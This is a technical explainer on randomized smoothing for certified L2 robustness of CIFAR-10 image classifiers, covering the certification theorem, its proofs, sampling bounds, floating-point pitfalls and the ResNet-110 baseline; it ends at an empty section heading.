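# Adversarially Pretrained and Denoised Base Classifiers for Certified L2 Robustness on CIFAR-10

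## Adversarial perturbations, smoothing and the role of the base classifier

Randomized smoothing is a method for building image classifiers whose predictions provably stay the same when someone alters the image slightly. It runs an ordinary classifier, called the base classifier, on many copies of the image with random noise added to each, and returns the most common label. The proof holds for any base classifier, but the size of the alteration it covers depends on how reliably the base classifier labels noisy images, so most of the progress since 2019 has come from better base classifiers. They are often tested on CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small colour photographs.

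### Small changes to an image

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, chosen by an attacker to make a classifier give the wrong label. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found such changes by searching for the ones that most increased a network's prediction error, and described them as "hardly perceptible". The same perturbation could also mislead a second network trained on different data, so the weakness was not specific to one training run. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates the problem with a picture of a panda that the network labels correctly and a perturbed copy that it labels wrongly, although a person can't see any difference between the two.

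"Small" needs a measure. Work on Gaussian smoothing mostly uses the L2 norm, which is ordinary Euclidean length. If $\delta_i$ is the change to the $i$-th number in the image, then

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels, each with a red, green and blue value, for a total of 3,072 numbers. Image files store each number as an integer from 0 to 255, and the convention here is to divide by 255 so the values lie between 0 and 1.

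If an attacker shifts each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255, the L2 norm of the perturbation is √3,072 × 2/255, or about 0.435. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) uses this conversion to turn a guarantee at L2 radius 0.435 into one about changes of 2/255 to every value.

An attacker with a fixed L2 budget can also concentrate it on fewer values. The table shows how far each value can move, in steps out of 255, if the attacker splits the budget equally among a given number of values.

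| Values changed | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 128 | 255 |
| 10 | 20 | 40 | 81 |
| 100 | 6.4 | 12.8 | 25.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 8.1 |
| all 3,072 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 4.6 |

The last column matches the scale that *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives for radius 1.0. At that radius, an attacker can change one colour value from black to full brightness, or every value in the image by fewer than five steps. At radius 0.25, the change is nearly invisible unless the attacker concentrates it in a few pixels.

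CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 images in ten classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. One percentage point of test accuracy is therefore 100 images, and random guessing scores 10%. The images are only 32 by 32 pixels, and this low resolution makes smoothing harder. Cohen and colleagues point out that a larger image of the same scene stays recognisable under heavier noise, and they prove that doubling the resolution can double the certified radius.

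### Empirical and certified defences

Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 without any defence and measured 96.0% accuracy on clean test images and 0.0% under attack. The attack was limited in the L-infinity norm rather than L2, so it could change each value in an image by at most 8 steps out of 255. Adversarial training, which attacks the current network at every training step and trains it on the resulting images with their correct labels, raised accuracy under attack to 45.8% but lowered clean accuracy to 87.3%.

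That 45.8% is an empirical result. It is how often one 20-step attack failed to find a damaging perturbation, and a better attack might find more. Adversarial training has held up fairly well against better attacks, but most other empirical defences have not. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) recount two cases in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*. Researchers proposed a training method called distillation as a robust defence, and others soon broke it. Another group argued that adversarial examples would rarely work in the physical world because small camera movements rotate and rescale the image, but a later attack survived both changes.

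A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the prediction, whatever method the attacker uses. Such proofs are hard to obtain for large networks. Exact methods determine whether a damaging perturbation exists, but according to Cohen and colleagues, as of 2019 nobody had made them work on networks with more than roughly 100,000 activations. Conservative methods either prove that no such perturbation exists or give no answer. They scale further, but had not reached networks large enough for ImageNet, the standard large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Both kinds of method must analyse the network's internals, either layer by layer or by bounding the network as a whole, and this analysis becomes intractable or very loose as the network grows.

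A certificate guarantees only that the prediction stays constant for perturbations within the stated L2 distance, and that prediction may be wrong. The usual metric, certified accuracy at radius r, therefore counts the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and with a certified radius of at least r. At radius 0, it equals clean accuracy.

### The smoothed classifier

Smoothing avoids the inside of the network altogether. Let $f$ be the base classifier, which maps an image to a label. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the label that $f$ gives most often when Gaussian noise lands on the image:

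$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The noise level $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise on each of the 3,072 values, and the draws are independent.

The noisy copies form a cloud of points around the image, and the base classifier's label for each point counts as one vote. Perturbing the image moves the centre of the cloud. If the move is short compared with the noise level, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so each label's share of the votes can change only by a limited amount, and a label with a large enough lead stays ahead. The certified radius is the distance the image can move with the winning label provably still in the lead. It grows with the noise level and with the winning label's share of the vote.

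The noise is far larger than the adversarial perturbations it protects against. At a noise level of 0.25, it typically moves a colour value by about 64 steps out of 255, and its L2 length is about 14, more than fifty times a radius of 0.25. Cohen and colleagues suggest, as one interpretation, that large random perturbations "drown out" small adversarial ones.

### From heuristic to tight guarantee

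Voting over noisy copies began as a heuristic. In *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, Cao and Gong (2017) sampled points uniformly from a small hypercube around the image and took a majority vote. On CIFAR-10, this cut the success rate of a strong targeted attack from 100% to less than 7%. But when they adapted their attacks to the defence by doubling the perturbation, the success rate reached 64% on MNIST. In *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017, conference version 2018) added noise before every convolution layer and averaged the outputs of repeated runs. Neither paper proved that its defence would resist an unknown attack.

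Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first guarantee in 2018 using differential privacy, which bounds how much the output distribution of a randomized computation on a database can change when one record changes. They treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records, so that a bound on privacy loss became a bound on what an attacker could achieve. Later that year, Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, proved a stronger guarantee with Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Cohen and colleagues then found the exact guarantee for Gaussian noise in 2019. At a noise level of 0.25, when the winning label has 90% of the vote and a single runner-up has the rest, the formula of Lecuyer and colleagues certifies a radius of about 0.10, that of Li and colleagues about 0.26, and that of Cohen and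 colleagues 0.32.

The 2019 guarantee is tight. Any perturbation longer than the certified radius changes the smoothed label for some base classifier with exactly the same vote shares, so no proof can certify a larger radius from the noise level and the vote shares alone. Researchers can still improve the vote shares, which at a fixed noise level depend entirely on the base classifier. Salman, Yang and colleagues offer no new certification method and attribute their gains to "the higher quality of our base classifiers".

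### Why an ordinary classifier fails as a base

The guarantee covers any base classifier, so smoothing can be applied to a network that is already trained. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) tested this on a standard ResNet-110, a 110-layer convolutional network, trained on clean CIFAR-10 images. The smoothed network's certified accuracy was 7% at radius 0.25, 3% at 0.5 and zero at 0.75.

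Even the 7% probably overstates the classifier's robustness. The same smoothed classifier had a clean accuracy of 10%, no better than guessing. A base classifier that gave every noisy image the same label would also score 10%, because CIFAR-10 has equally many test images in each class, and all its predictions would be certified, though useless. Most likely, the network's output under noise has little to do with the image.

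The cause is that the network is trained on clean images but used on noisy ones. In 3,072 dimensions, Gaussian noise moves nearly every copy of an image about the same long distance from the original. Cohen and colleagues note that at moderately high noise levels the distributions of noisy and natural images hardly overlap, so there is no reason to expect a network trained on clean images to label the noisy ones correctly. Liu and colleagues had earlier found that adding their noise layers to a conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network only at test time reduced its accuracy to about 20%, even without an attack.

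An ordinary network tolerates very mild noise. Cao and Gong's noise did not reduce accuracy, because they chose the largest hypercube at which accuracy on held-out images did not drop. But such mild noise is of limited use for certification, since the certified radius shrinks in proportion to the noise level.

One remaining remedy is to train the base classifier on noisy images (Gaussian augmentation), so that its training data resemble the inputs it classifies during the vote. The other is to keep the classifier unchanged and put a denoiser in front of it, a second network that cleans up each noisy copy before classification. The proof still applies because the denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier. In the experiments of Salman, Sun and colleagues, a noise-trained ResNet-110 reached 59% at radius 0.25, and a standard ResNet-110 with a denoiser trained for it reached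 56%.

The denoiser only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the defender added, whose distribution the defender knows exactly. Earlier defences had the harder task of filtering out the attacker's perturbation, and attackers learned to get around the filter. Training on noisy images has the same advantage as denoising. As Li and colleagues observe, robustness to random noise is much easier to achieve than robustness to carefully crafted changes, and smoothing converts the first into the second.

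### What "adversarially pretrained" means

Pretraining ordinarily means training a network on a large dataset of clean images. Fine-tuning then continues the training, usually for a shorter time, on the smaller dataset of interest. Pretraining helps because the network learns from more images.

An adversarially pretrained base classifier is first trained on ImageNet32, a larger dataset made by shrinking ImageNet images to 32 by 32 pixels to match CIFAR-10, and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. The pretraining uses SmoothAdv, which is adversarial training against attacks on the smoothed classifier. Salman, Yang and colleagues took the idea from Hendrycks and colleagues, who attacked the network itself, without smoothing and under an L-infinity limit, and reported only empirical results.

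The attack during pretraining is essential. Hendrycks and colleagues found that pretraining without an adversary "does not provide substantial robustness", and neither did pretraining against a targeted adversary, which pushes the network towards a particular wrong label. Only pretraining against an untargeted adversary, which can cause any error, gave them a network worth fine-tuning. The term "adversarially pretrained" can still mislead, because it mentions only the first stage. *Adversarial Robustness* (2020), which combined adversarial training with self-supervised pretraining (learning from images without human labels), found that adversarial pretraining improved the final network and shortened fine-tuning, but adversarial fine-tuning contributed most to robustness.

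## How the certified radius is computed

A short formula gives the certified radius from the noise level and the vote shares. The vote shares cannot be computed exactly for a neural network, so they are estimated by sampling, and the number of samples limits how large a radius can be certified.

### The theorem

Let $p_A$ be the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy of the image $x$ the winning label $c_A$, and let $p_B$ be the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier still returns $c_A$ after any perturbation shorter than

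$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $\Phi(a)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $a$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)$ is 0, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33. The theorem holds even if the base classifier is partly random. It also holds with a lower bound in place of $p_A$ and an upper bound in place of $p_B$, so it can be applied using bounds estimated from samples.

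All labels other than the winner share the remaining probability, $1-p_A$, so the runner-up can't have more than that. Putting $1-p_A$ in place of $p_B$ gives the form that most papers use:

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

This version certifies a radius only if the winning class has more than half the votes. If the winner has 45% and the runner-up has 20%, the full formula gives a radius of 0.36σ, while this version gives none.

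Because $\Phi^{-1}$ rises steeply near 1, each additional vote increases the radius most when the winning class already has nearly all the votes. Raising that class's share from 60% to 70% adds 0.27σ to the radius, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.76σ.

### Proof by the worst-case classifier

Suppose there are only two classes, and fix a perturbation $\delta$. The prediction stays $c_A$ if $c_A$ still gets more than half the votes when the noise is centred on $x+\delta$. We know only that the base classifier gives $c_A$ at least a share $p_A$ of the votes when the noise is centred on $x$. Among all classifiers that satisfy this bound, we therefore look for the one that gives $c_A$ the smallest share at $x+\delta$. If $c_A$ has a majority under that classifier, it has a majority under every classifier that satisfies the bound, including the base classifier.

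To construct it, choose the region of inputs that get the label $c_A$. The region must contain probability $p_A$ under the original noise and as little as possible under the shifted noise, so we fill it with the points where the shifted density is smallest relative to the original one. For two Gaussians of equal width, the ratio of the densities at a point $z$ is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta^{T}(z-x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

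The ratio depends on $z$ only through $\delta^T(z-x)$, which measures how far $z$ lies from $x$ in the direction of the perturbation. The ratio is lowest at points furthest in the opposite direction. Adding points to the region in order of increasing ratio until it contains probability $p_A$ gives a half-space with a boundary perpendicular to $\delta$, so the worst-case base classifier is linear.

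Any other region with the same probability at $x$ must leave out some points of the half-space and include points beyond the boundary. The included points have a higher ratio than the ones they replace, so the exchange can only raise the share of $c_A$ at $x+\delta$. This is the reasoning behind the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the most powerful statistical test for distinguishing two distributions.

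The rest is a calculation in one dimension. The boundary must lie a distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ ahead of $x$ for the half-space to contain probability $p_A$. Moving the image by $\|\delta\|_2$ straight towards the boundary uses up that much of the distance, and the share of $c_A$ becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

This exceeds one half exactly when $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, which is the short form of the theorem.

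With more than two classes, the same argument with a half-space on the far side of the image gives an upper bound of $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$ on the runner-up's share. Setting this equal to the lower bound on the top class's share and solving for $\|\delta\|_2$ gives the full formula for the certified radius.

### Proof by a bound on the slope

Salman and colleagues gave a shorter proof in their 2019 paper on adversarial training, based on how fast a label's share can change as the image moves. They showed that if $p(x)$ is the share of one label at $x$, then $\Phi^{-1}(p(x))$ is Lipschitz with constant $1/\sigma$, meaning that it changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance.

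Let $h(z)$ be 1 where the base classifier gives the label and 0 elsewhere, let $Z$ be a standard normal vector, and let $u$ be a direction of length 1. The slope of the share in that direction is

$$u\cdot\nabla p(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(x+\sigma Z)\,(Z\cdot u)\big].$$

For a given share $p$, this average is largest when the label covers exactly the noise vectors that point furthest along $u$. That region is again a half-space, and the slope there is $\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))/\sigma$, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. The derivative of $\Phi^{-1}$ at $p$ is $1/\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))$, so by the chain rule the density cancels and the slope of $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is $1/\sigma$.

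The theorem holds because a perturbation of length $\|\delta\|_2$ lowers $\Phi^{-1}$ of the top class's probability by at most $\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$ and raises that of any other class by at most the same amount. The gap between them can't close until $2\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$ reaches $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$, so the label can't change within a distance $R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$.

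Applying $\Phi^{-1}$ before bounding the slope is essential. Salman and colleagues also bounded the slope of the untransformed share, but that bound never certifies a radius of more than about 0.63σ, even when the vote is unanimous.

Multiplying the slope bound by σ shows that the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ shrinks by no more than the distance the image moves. If an image has a radius of 0.57 and an attacker moves it by 0.1, the new image still has a radius of at least 0.47.

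### What tightness leaves out

The guarantee is tight because the linear classifier in the Neyman-Pearson argument has the required vote shares and its smoothed label changes just beyond $R$. The network under test may be much more robust than its certificate guarantees.

Cohen and colleagues showed that if the base classifier is linear and there are two classes, smoothing changes none of its predictions, and the certified radius equals the true distance to the decision boundary. At the other extreme, they constructed classifiers whose smoothed prediction is the same for every input but whose certified radius is arbitrarily close to zero.

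An example on the number line shows how this happens. Suppose the noise level is 1 and the base classifier returns one label between −0.61 and 0.61 and another label everywhere else. With the noise centred on 0, the outer label gets about 54% of the votes. Its share grows as the centre moves away from 0, because more of the noise falls outside the interval. The smoothed classifier therefore returns the outer label everywhere, but the theorem certifies a radius of only 0.1 at 0, because the same 54% could have come from a base classifier that returns that label on a half-space.

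### Estimating the vote

Cohen and colleagues provide two sampling procedures. CERTIFY returns a label with a radius, and PREDICT returns only a label. With their usual settings, CERTIFY works as follows.

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most frequent label as the guess.
2. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the guessed label.
3. From that count, compute a lower bound on $p_A$ that is valid with 99.9% confidence.
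4. If the bound is above one half, return the guessed label and the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, with the bound in place of $p_A$. Otherwise abstain.

CERTIFY uses separate samples to guess the top label and to bound that label's probability. The label with the most votes probably received slightly more than its expected share, so reusing those votes would bias the bound upward. A wrong guess rarely leads to a false certificate, because a label with probability below one half will almost never get a lower bound above one half, and CERTIFY abstains without such a bound. In practice 100 samples are enough for the guess, because the base classifier usually gives most noisy copies of an input the same label.

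Step 3 uses the Clopper-Pearson bound, a standard confidence bound for proportions from 1934. If $k$ of $n$ votes go to the guessed label, the bound is the value of $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i} = \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted failure rate, here 0.001. With any smaller $p$, a count of $k$ or more would turn up less than once in a thousand runs. The bound uses the exact binomial distribution, so it is valid for any number of samples.

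If 99,000 of the 100,000 votes agree, the observed share is 0.99 and the lower bound is about 0.989, for which $\Phi^{-1}$ is 2.29. The radius is then about 0.57 at a noise level of 0.25 and about 1.14 at 0.5. The table gives the same calculation for other counts.

| Votes for the winner, of 100,000 | Lower bound on its probability | Radius in units of σ | Radius at σ = 0.25 | Radius at σ = 0.5 |
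|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 0.595 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 90,000 | 0.897 | 1.26 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| 99,000 | 0.9890 | 2.29 | 0.57 | 1.14 |
| 99,900 | 0.9987 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 99,990 | 0.99976 | 3.49 | 0.87 | 1.75 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81 | 0.95 | 1.91 |

Both σ columns use the same vote count. A real base classifier makes more mistakes under heavier noise, so doubling σ doesn't double the radius.

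Lowering the failure rate from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000 reduces the radius only slightly. The image with 99,000 votes still has a radius of 0.57 at a noise level of 0.25.

The failure rate applies to each image separately, so over the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, CERTIFY could return up to ten false certificates on average. Cohen and colleagues therefore call their results "approximate certified accuracy" and derive a correction that turns the measured accuracy into a lower bound on the true certified accuracy. For a measured accuracy of 60%, the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is 59.8% on the full test set and 59.0% on a subsample of 500 images. They consider the difference negligible and report uncorrected figures.

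PREDICT needs far fewer samples because it only has to identify the top label. It counts the votes for the top two labels and tests whether a fair coin could plausibly have produced the split between them. If the test rejects that hypothesis at the level $\alpha$, PREDICT returns the top label; otherwise it abstains. With 100 votes divided between two labels and a failure rate of 0.001, it needs a split of at least 67 to 33 to return a label. On ImageNet at a noise level of 0.25, PREDICT abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Most of the abstentions at 100 samples were on images that the smoothed classifier mislabels anyway.

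The theorem guarantees that the winning class stays ahead within the certified radius, but its lead may be tiny near the edge. An attacker who brings the vote close to an even split there can make PREDICT abstain most of the time without changing the true winner. Cohen and colleagues note that one could instead certify a smaller radius within which the winner keeps a fixed margin.

CERTIFY is slow. It took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on one graphics card, which comes to about 42 hours for the full test set.

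### The ceiling on the radius

Even a perfect base classifier can't get an unlimited radius from a finite sample. If all $n$ votes agree, the equation for the Clopper-Pearson bound reduces to $p^n = \alpha$, so the bound is $\alpha^{1/n}$ and the largest possible radius is

$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\alpha^{1/n}\right).$$

At the usual failure rate of 0.001, the ceiling rises very slowly with the number of samples.

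| Samples | Ceiling in units of σ | σ = 0.12 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 2.46 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 1.23 | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 3.20 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 3.81 | 0.46 | 0.95 | 1.91 | 3.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35 | 0.52 | 1.09 | 2.17 | 4.35 |

With 100,000 samples, the certified radius cannot exceed 3.81σ. At a noise level of 0.25, a radius of 1.0 is 4σ, so certified accuracy there is zero for any base classifier. Even if all samples agree, certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 samples, and 5σ takes about 24 million.

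On a plot of certified accuracy against radius, the curve falls gradually and then drops straight to zero at the ceiling. Kung and Chen (2024), in *Towards Large Certified Radius in Randomized Smoothing Using Quasiconcave Optimization*, call this the truncation or waterfall effect and reduce it by choosing a separate noise level for each image. The height of the drop is the share of images for which the base classifier labels every noisy copy correctly. A tall drop means a higher noise level or more samples would have certified larger radii for many of those images.

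### The trade-off set by the noise level

Increasing the noise level σ raises the maximum certifiable radius and multiplies every value of $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ by a larger number, but it also hides more of the image, which lowers $p_A$. To certify a radius $r$, the top class needs a vote share of at least $\Phi(r/\sigma)$. For a radius of 0.5, that share is 97.7% at σ = 0.25, 84.1% at σ = 0.5 and 69.1% at σ = 1.0. At σ = 0.12, the required share is too close to 100% for 100,000 samples to establish.

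The noise-trained networks of Cohen and colleagues show how the two effects balance on CIFAR-10. Their clean accuracy falls from 83% at a noise level of 0.12 to 77% at 0.25, 66% at 0.5 and 47% at 1.0. At radius 0.5, certified accuracy is zero for the network trained at noise level 0.12, 42% at 0.25, 43% at 0.5 and 34% at 1.0. The network at noise level 1.0 needs the smallest majority to certify this radius, but it misclassifies too many images to benefit. At radius 1.5 it has the highest certified accuracy, 14% compared with 8% for the network at 0.5.

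Therefore, no single noise level is best at every radius, but a base classifier that stays accurate under heavier noise reduces the trade-off.

### Better estimates from the same votes

CERTIFY is valid but conservative, and researchers have improved its statistics without changing the base classifier. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) starts with the Clopper-Pearson bound. A count of votes can take only $n+1$ values, so there are only $n+1$ possible bounds, and for most true probabilities the bound fails less often than the permitted 0.1%. When the true probability is above $\alpha^{1/n}$, the bound never fails. CERTIFY therefore certifies a smaller radius than the permitted failure rate would allow.

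Voráček's remedy is to draw one extra random number, uniform between 0 and 1, and use it to interpolate between the bounds for neighbouring counts. The resulting bound fails exactly as often as permitted, and he proves that no other valid bound is less conservative. Most images gain very little, because the improvement is concentrated near the ceiling. For a unanimous vote of 100,000, a draw of 0.5 raises the radius from 3.81σ to 3.84σ.

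Dropping the shortcut $p_B = 1-p_A$ gives a larger gain. Cohen and colleagues chose it because the votes that don't go to the winner tend to go to a single runner-up. Voráček instead split the failure allowance between a lower bound on $p_A$ and a separate upper bound on $p_B$. For a CIFAR-10 model at a noise level of 1, this raised the average certified radius (the mean over test images, with misclassified ones counted as zero) from 0.50 to 0.61. The gain should be smaller at low noise levels, where the winner usually has nearly all the votes and the two formulas give almost the same radius.

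The number of samples is the other source of waste. Often one only wants to know whether an image is robust at a preset radius, and a few dozen samples may be enough to tell, but CERTIFY still draws all 100,000. Stopping as soon as the result looks good would break the guarantee, because each additional check of the data adds another chance of certifying the image wrongly.

Voráček solves this with confidence sequences, which give an interval for $p_A$ after every vote. With 99.9% confidence, all the intervals contain the true value simultaneously. One way to build them is to set up an imaginary betting game on the votes for each candidate value of $p_A$, which would be fair if that value were correct. A gambler in a fair game has at most a one in 1,000 chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 1,000. So if betting against a candidate value wins that much, we can discard the value,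 regardless of when we stop collecting votes.

Voráček measured the average number of samples needed to decide whether an image was robust at a given radius on a CIFAR-10 network. The comparison method was a 2022 scheme by Horváth and colleagues that tries 100, 1,000, 10,000 and finally 120,000 samples, dividing the allowed probability of failure equally among the four attempts.

| Radius | Staged scheme | Betting | Staged scheme, retrained network | Betting, retrained network |
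|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,976 | 531 | 4,150 | 2,206 |
| 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,169 | 2,266 | 1,665 |
| 2.0 | 4,623 | 2,130 | 4,760 | 3,932 |

The betting method needed fewer samples every time, but the reduction ranged from about a sixth to nearly three quarters and changed considerably when Voráček retrained the same network. Both methods used a small fraction of 100,000 samples, but they only test whether an image can be certified at one radius and don't produce the full curve of certified accuracy. To estimate $p_A$ to within an interval of width 0.01, the betting method needed about 200,000 samples per image on average.

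### Certificates that use more than the vote share

Certifying a larger radius at the same noise level and vote shares requires more information about the base classifier. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gets this information from a second vote with a different noise distribution, typically the original one with all the long noise vectors removed. A base classifier that is nearly always right on the shorter vectors cannot be the worst-case linear one, whose boundary is close enough to the image that it mislabels some short vectors too. Ruling out such classifiers allows a larger certified radius.

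For two classes, the method certifies the true robust radius of the smoothed classifier if the second distribution covers exactly the region where the base classifier gives one label. Finding such a distribution for a neural network is hard, so Li and colleagues also prove a result under a weaker condition, that the base classifier makes no mistakes when the noise vector is shorter than a certain length. If the smoothing noise is a modified Gaussian, the certified radius is at least $0.02\,\sigma\sqrt{d}$ under this condition for sufficiently large $d$, where $d$ is the number of values in the image.

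This result is attractive for large images because its radius grows with $\sqrt{d}$, while the ordinary certificate doesn't grow with $d$. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, however, $0.02\sqrt{d}$ is only about 1.1, and an ordinary certificate can reach 3.81σ, so the theorem is of little use for CIFAR-10. In experiments, however, the method also certified larger radii than the ordinary theorem on CIFAR-10, using 100,000 samples, a practical number. Other researchers had tried adding the gradient of the vote share, but Li and colleagues found that this brought only marginal gains and required many samples.

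*UniCR* (Hong, Wang and Hong, 2022) computes the radius numerically for any continuous noise distribution. The method scales a perturbation to the point where the guarantee fails, then searches over directions for the shortest such perturbation. For Gaussian noise, the results closely match the formula of Cohen and colleagues. The method can also adjust the shape of the noise to enlarge the radius, and from such experiments Hong and colleagues conclude that Gaussian noise is not the best choice against L2 perturbations. Their largest reported improvement, 38.78% in an overall score, is the best case across several norms and datasets. Unlike a closed formula, a numerical search could miss the shortest perturbation and give a radius that is too large.

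These refinements have not replaced the original procedure. In 2024 Voráček still described 100,000 samples and a failure rate of 0.001 as standard practice. Sharing a procedure makes base classifiers easier to compare, because a higher certified accuracy then reflects a better classifier rather than a better statistical method.

### Rounding errors

Both proofs treat the image and the noise as real numbers with unlimited precision, but computers round them. Voráček and Hein (2022) showed in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* that the rounding errors can invalidate the guarantee, even though they are in the eighth decimal place, far smaller than noise of 0.25.

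The proofs rely on the overlap between the noise around an image and the noise around its perturbed copy. When a computer adds noise to a pixel value and rounds the sum, the last digits can depend on the original value, so some results can come from one value but not from a slightly different one. This is rare for a single pixel, but an image has thousands of values. Voráček and Hein estimate that for a typical CIFAR-10 image there is another, differing by at most 2/255 in any value, such that a noisy copy of the first has at most about a 2 in 10 million chance of also being a possible noisy copy of the second. The noise around two such images hardly overlaps on a computer, so the votes at one need not limit what the votes at the other can be.

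A base classifier that reacts to these traces can obtain false certificates. In one deliberately simple construction, the standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26, although an input with a different label was only about 0.8 away. Voráček and Hein also treated CIFAR-10 as a two-class problem and proved that a classifier exists with 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 test images. Each of those images has an adversarial example within distance 1. They worry that a dishonest company could use such a classifier to pass a certification test on known images.

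They fix this by deliberately rounding much more coarsely, with a step in front of the network that rounds every noisy value to the nearest multiple of 1/255. This step counts as part of the base classifier, so the theorem applies unchanged. A noisy value can now take only a limited number of levels, and the probability of each can be calculated in advance to any desired precision. The program then uses random integers to draw the rounded noisy value directly from these probabilities, instead of adding Gaussian noise to each pixel. The only remaining assumption about randomness is access to fair coin tosses.

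On a ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10, certification took 9.87 seconds per image with the fix and 9.82 without it when all images shared one set of noise samples. With new noise for each image, it took 31.70 seconds. Sharing the noise keeps each certificate valid, but failures on different images are no longer independent. Cohen and colleagues' correction for certified accuracy assumes independence, so it would not apply unchanged.

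The fix hardly changed the measured accuracies. Voráček and Hein ran both procedures on 500 test images, using ResNet-110 networks released by Salman and colleagues. At a noise level of 0.25 and a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 60.0% with the fix and 60.2% without, a difference of one image. Across four noise levels and nine radii, the two procedures never differed by more than two images. Ordinary training doesn't seem to produce networks whose certified accuracy is inflated by rounding errors, so published CIFAR-10 figures are probably about right, although Voráček and Hein point out that finding no counterexample in these networks doesn't rule one out in others.

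## The noise-trained ResNet-110 and why it became the standard baseline

Cohen and colleagues tested their theorem on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-110 trained on noisy images. The architecture was four years old in 2019, and the only unusual step in training was adding the noise. Later researchers compared their own base classifiers with this network, and many also kept its architecture.

### The network

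ResNet-110 comes from work on why very deep networks were hard to train. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) found that beyond a certain depth, extra layers made a convolutional network worse even on its training images. This was odd because the extra layers could in principle have passed their input through unchanged. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary 110-layer network had an error rate above 60%.

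Their solution was the residual block. In ResNet-110, each block has two convolutional layers that compute a correction $F(x)$, and a shortcut adds the block's input back to the result:

$$y = F(x) + x.$$

If a block isn't useful, training only has to push its weights towards zero, which is easier than learning to copy the input through several nonlinear layers.

The network has one convolutional layer followed by 54 residual blocks in three stages. It then averages over all positions and passes the result to a layer with ten outputs, one per class. Each stage has half the resolution of the previous one and twice as many filters, the small pattern detectors that a convolutional layer applies at every position.

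| Stage | Resolution | Filters per layer | Convolutional layers | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 × 32 | 16 | 36 | 0.08 million |
| 2 | 16 × 16 | 32 | 36 | 0.33 million |
| 3 | 8 × 8 | 64 | 36 | 1.31 million |

ResNet-110 has 1.7 million parameters, three quarters of them in the last stage. That is small for such a deep network because the layers are very narrow. He and colleagues kept the design simple because they wanted to study depth rather than set an accuracy record.

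On clean CIFAR-10 images, ResNet-110 averaged 6.61% error over five training runs. ResNet-20, which has the same design but only three blocks per stage and 0.27 million parameters, had 8.75% error. A version with 1,202 layers and 19.4 million parameters did worse than ResNet-110, at 7.93%, which He and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

### Keeping radii in pixel units

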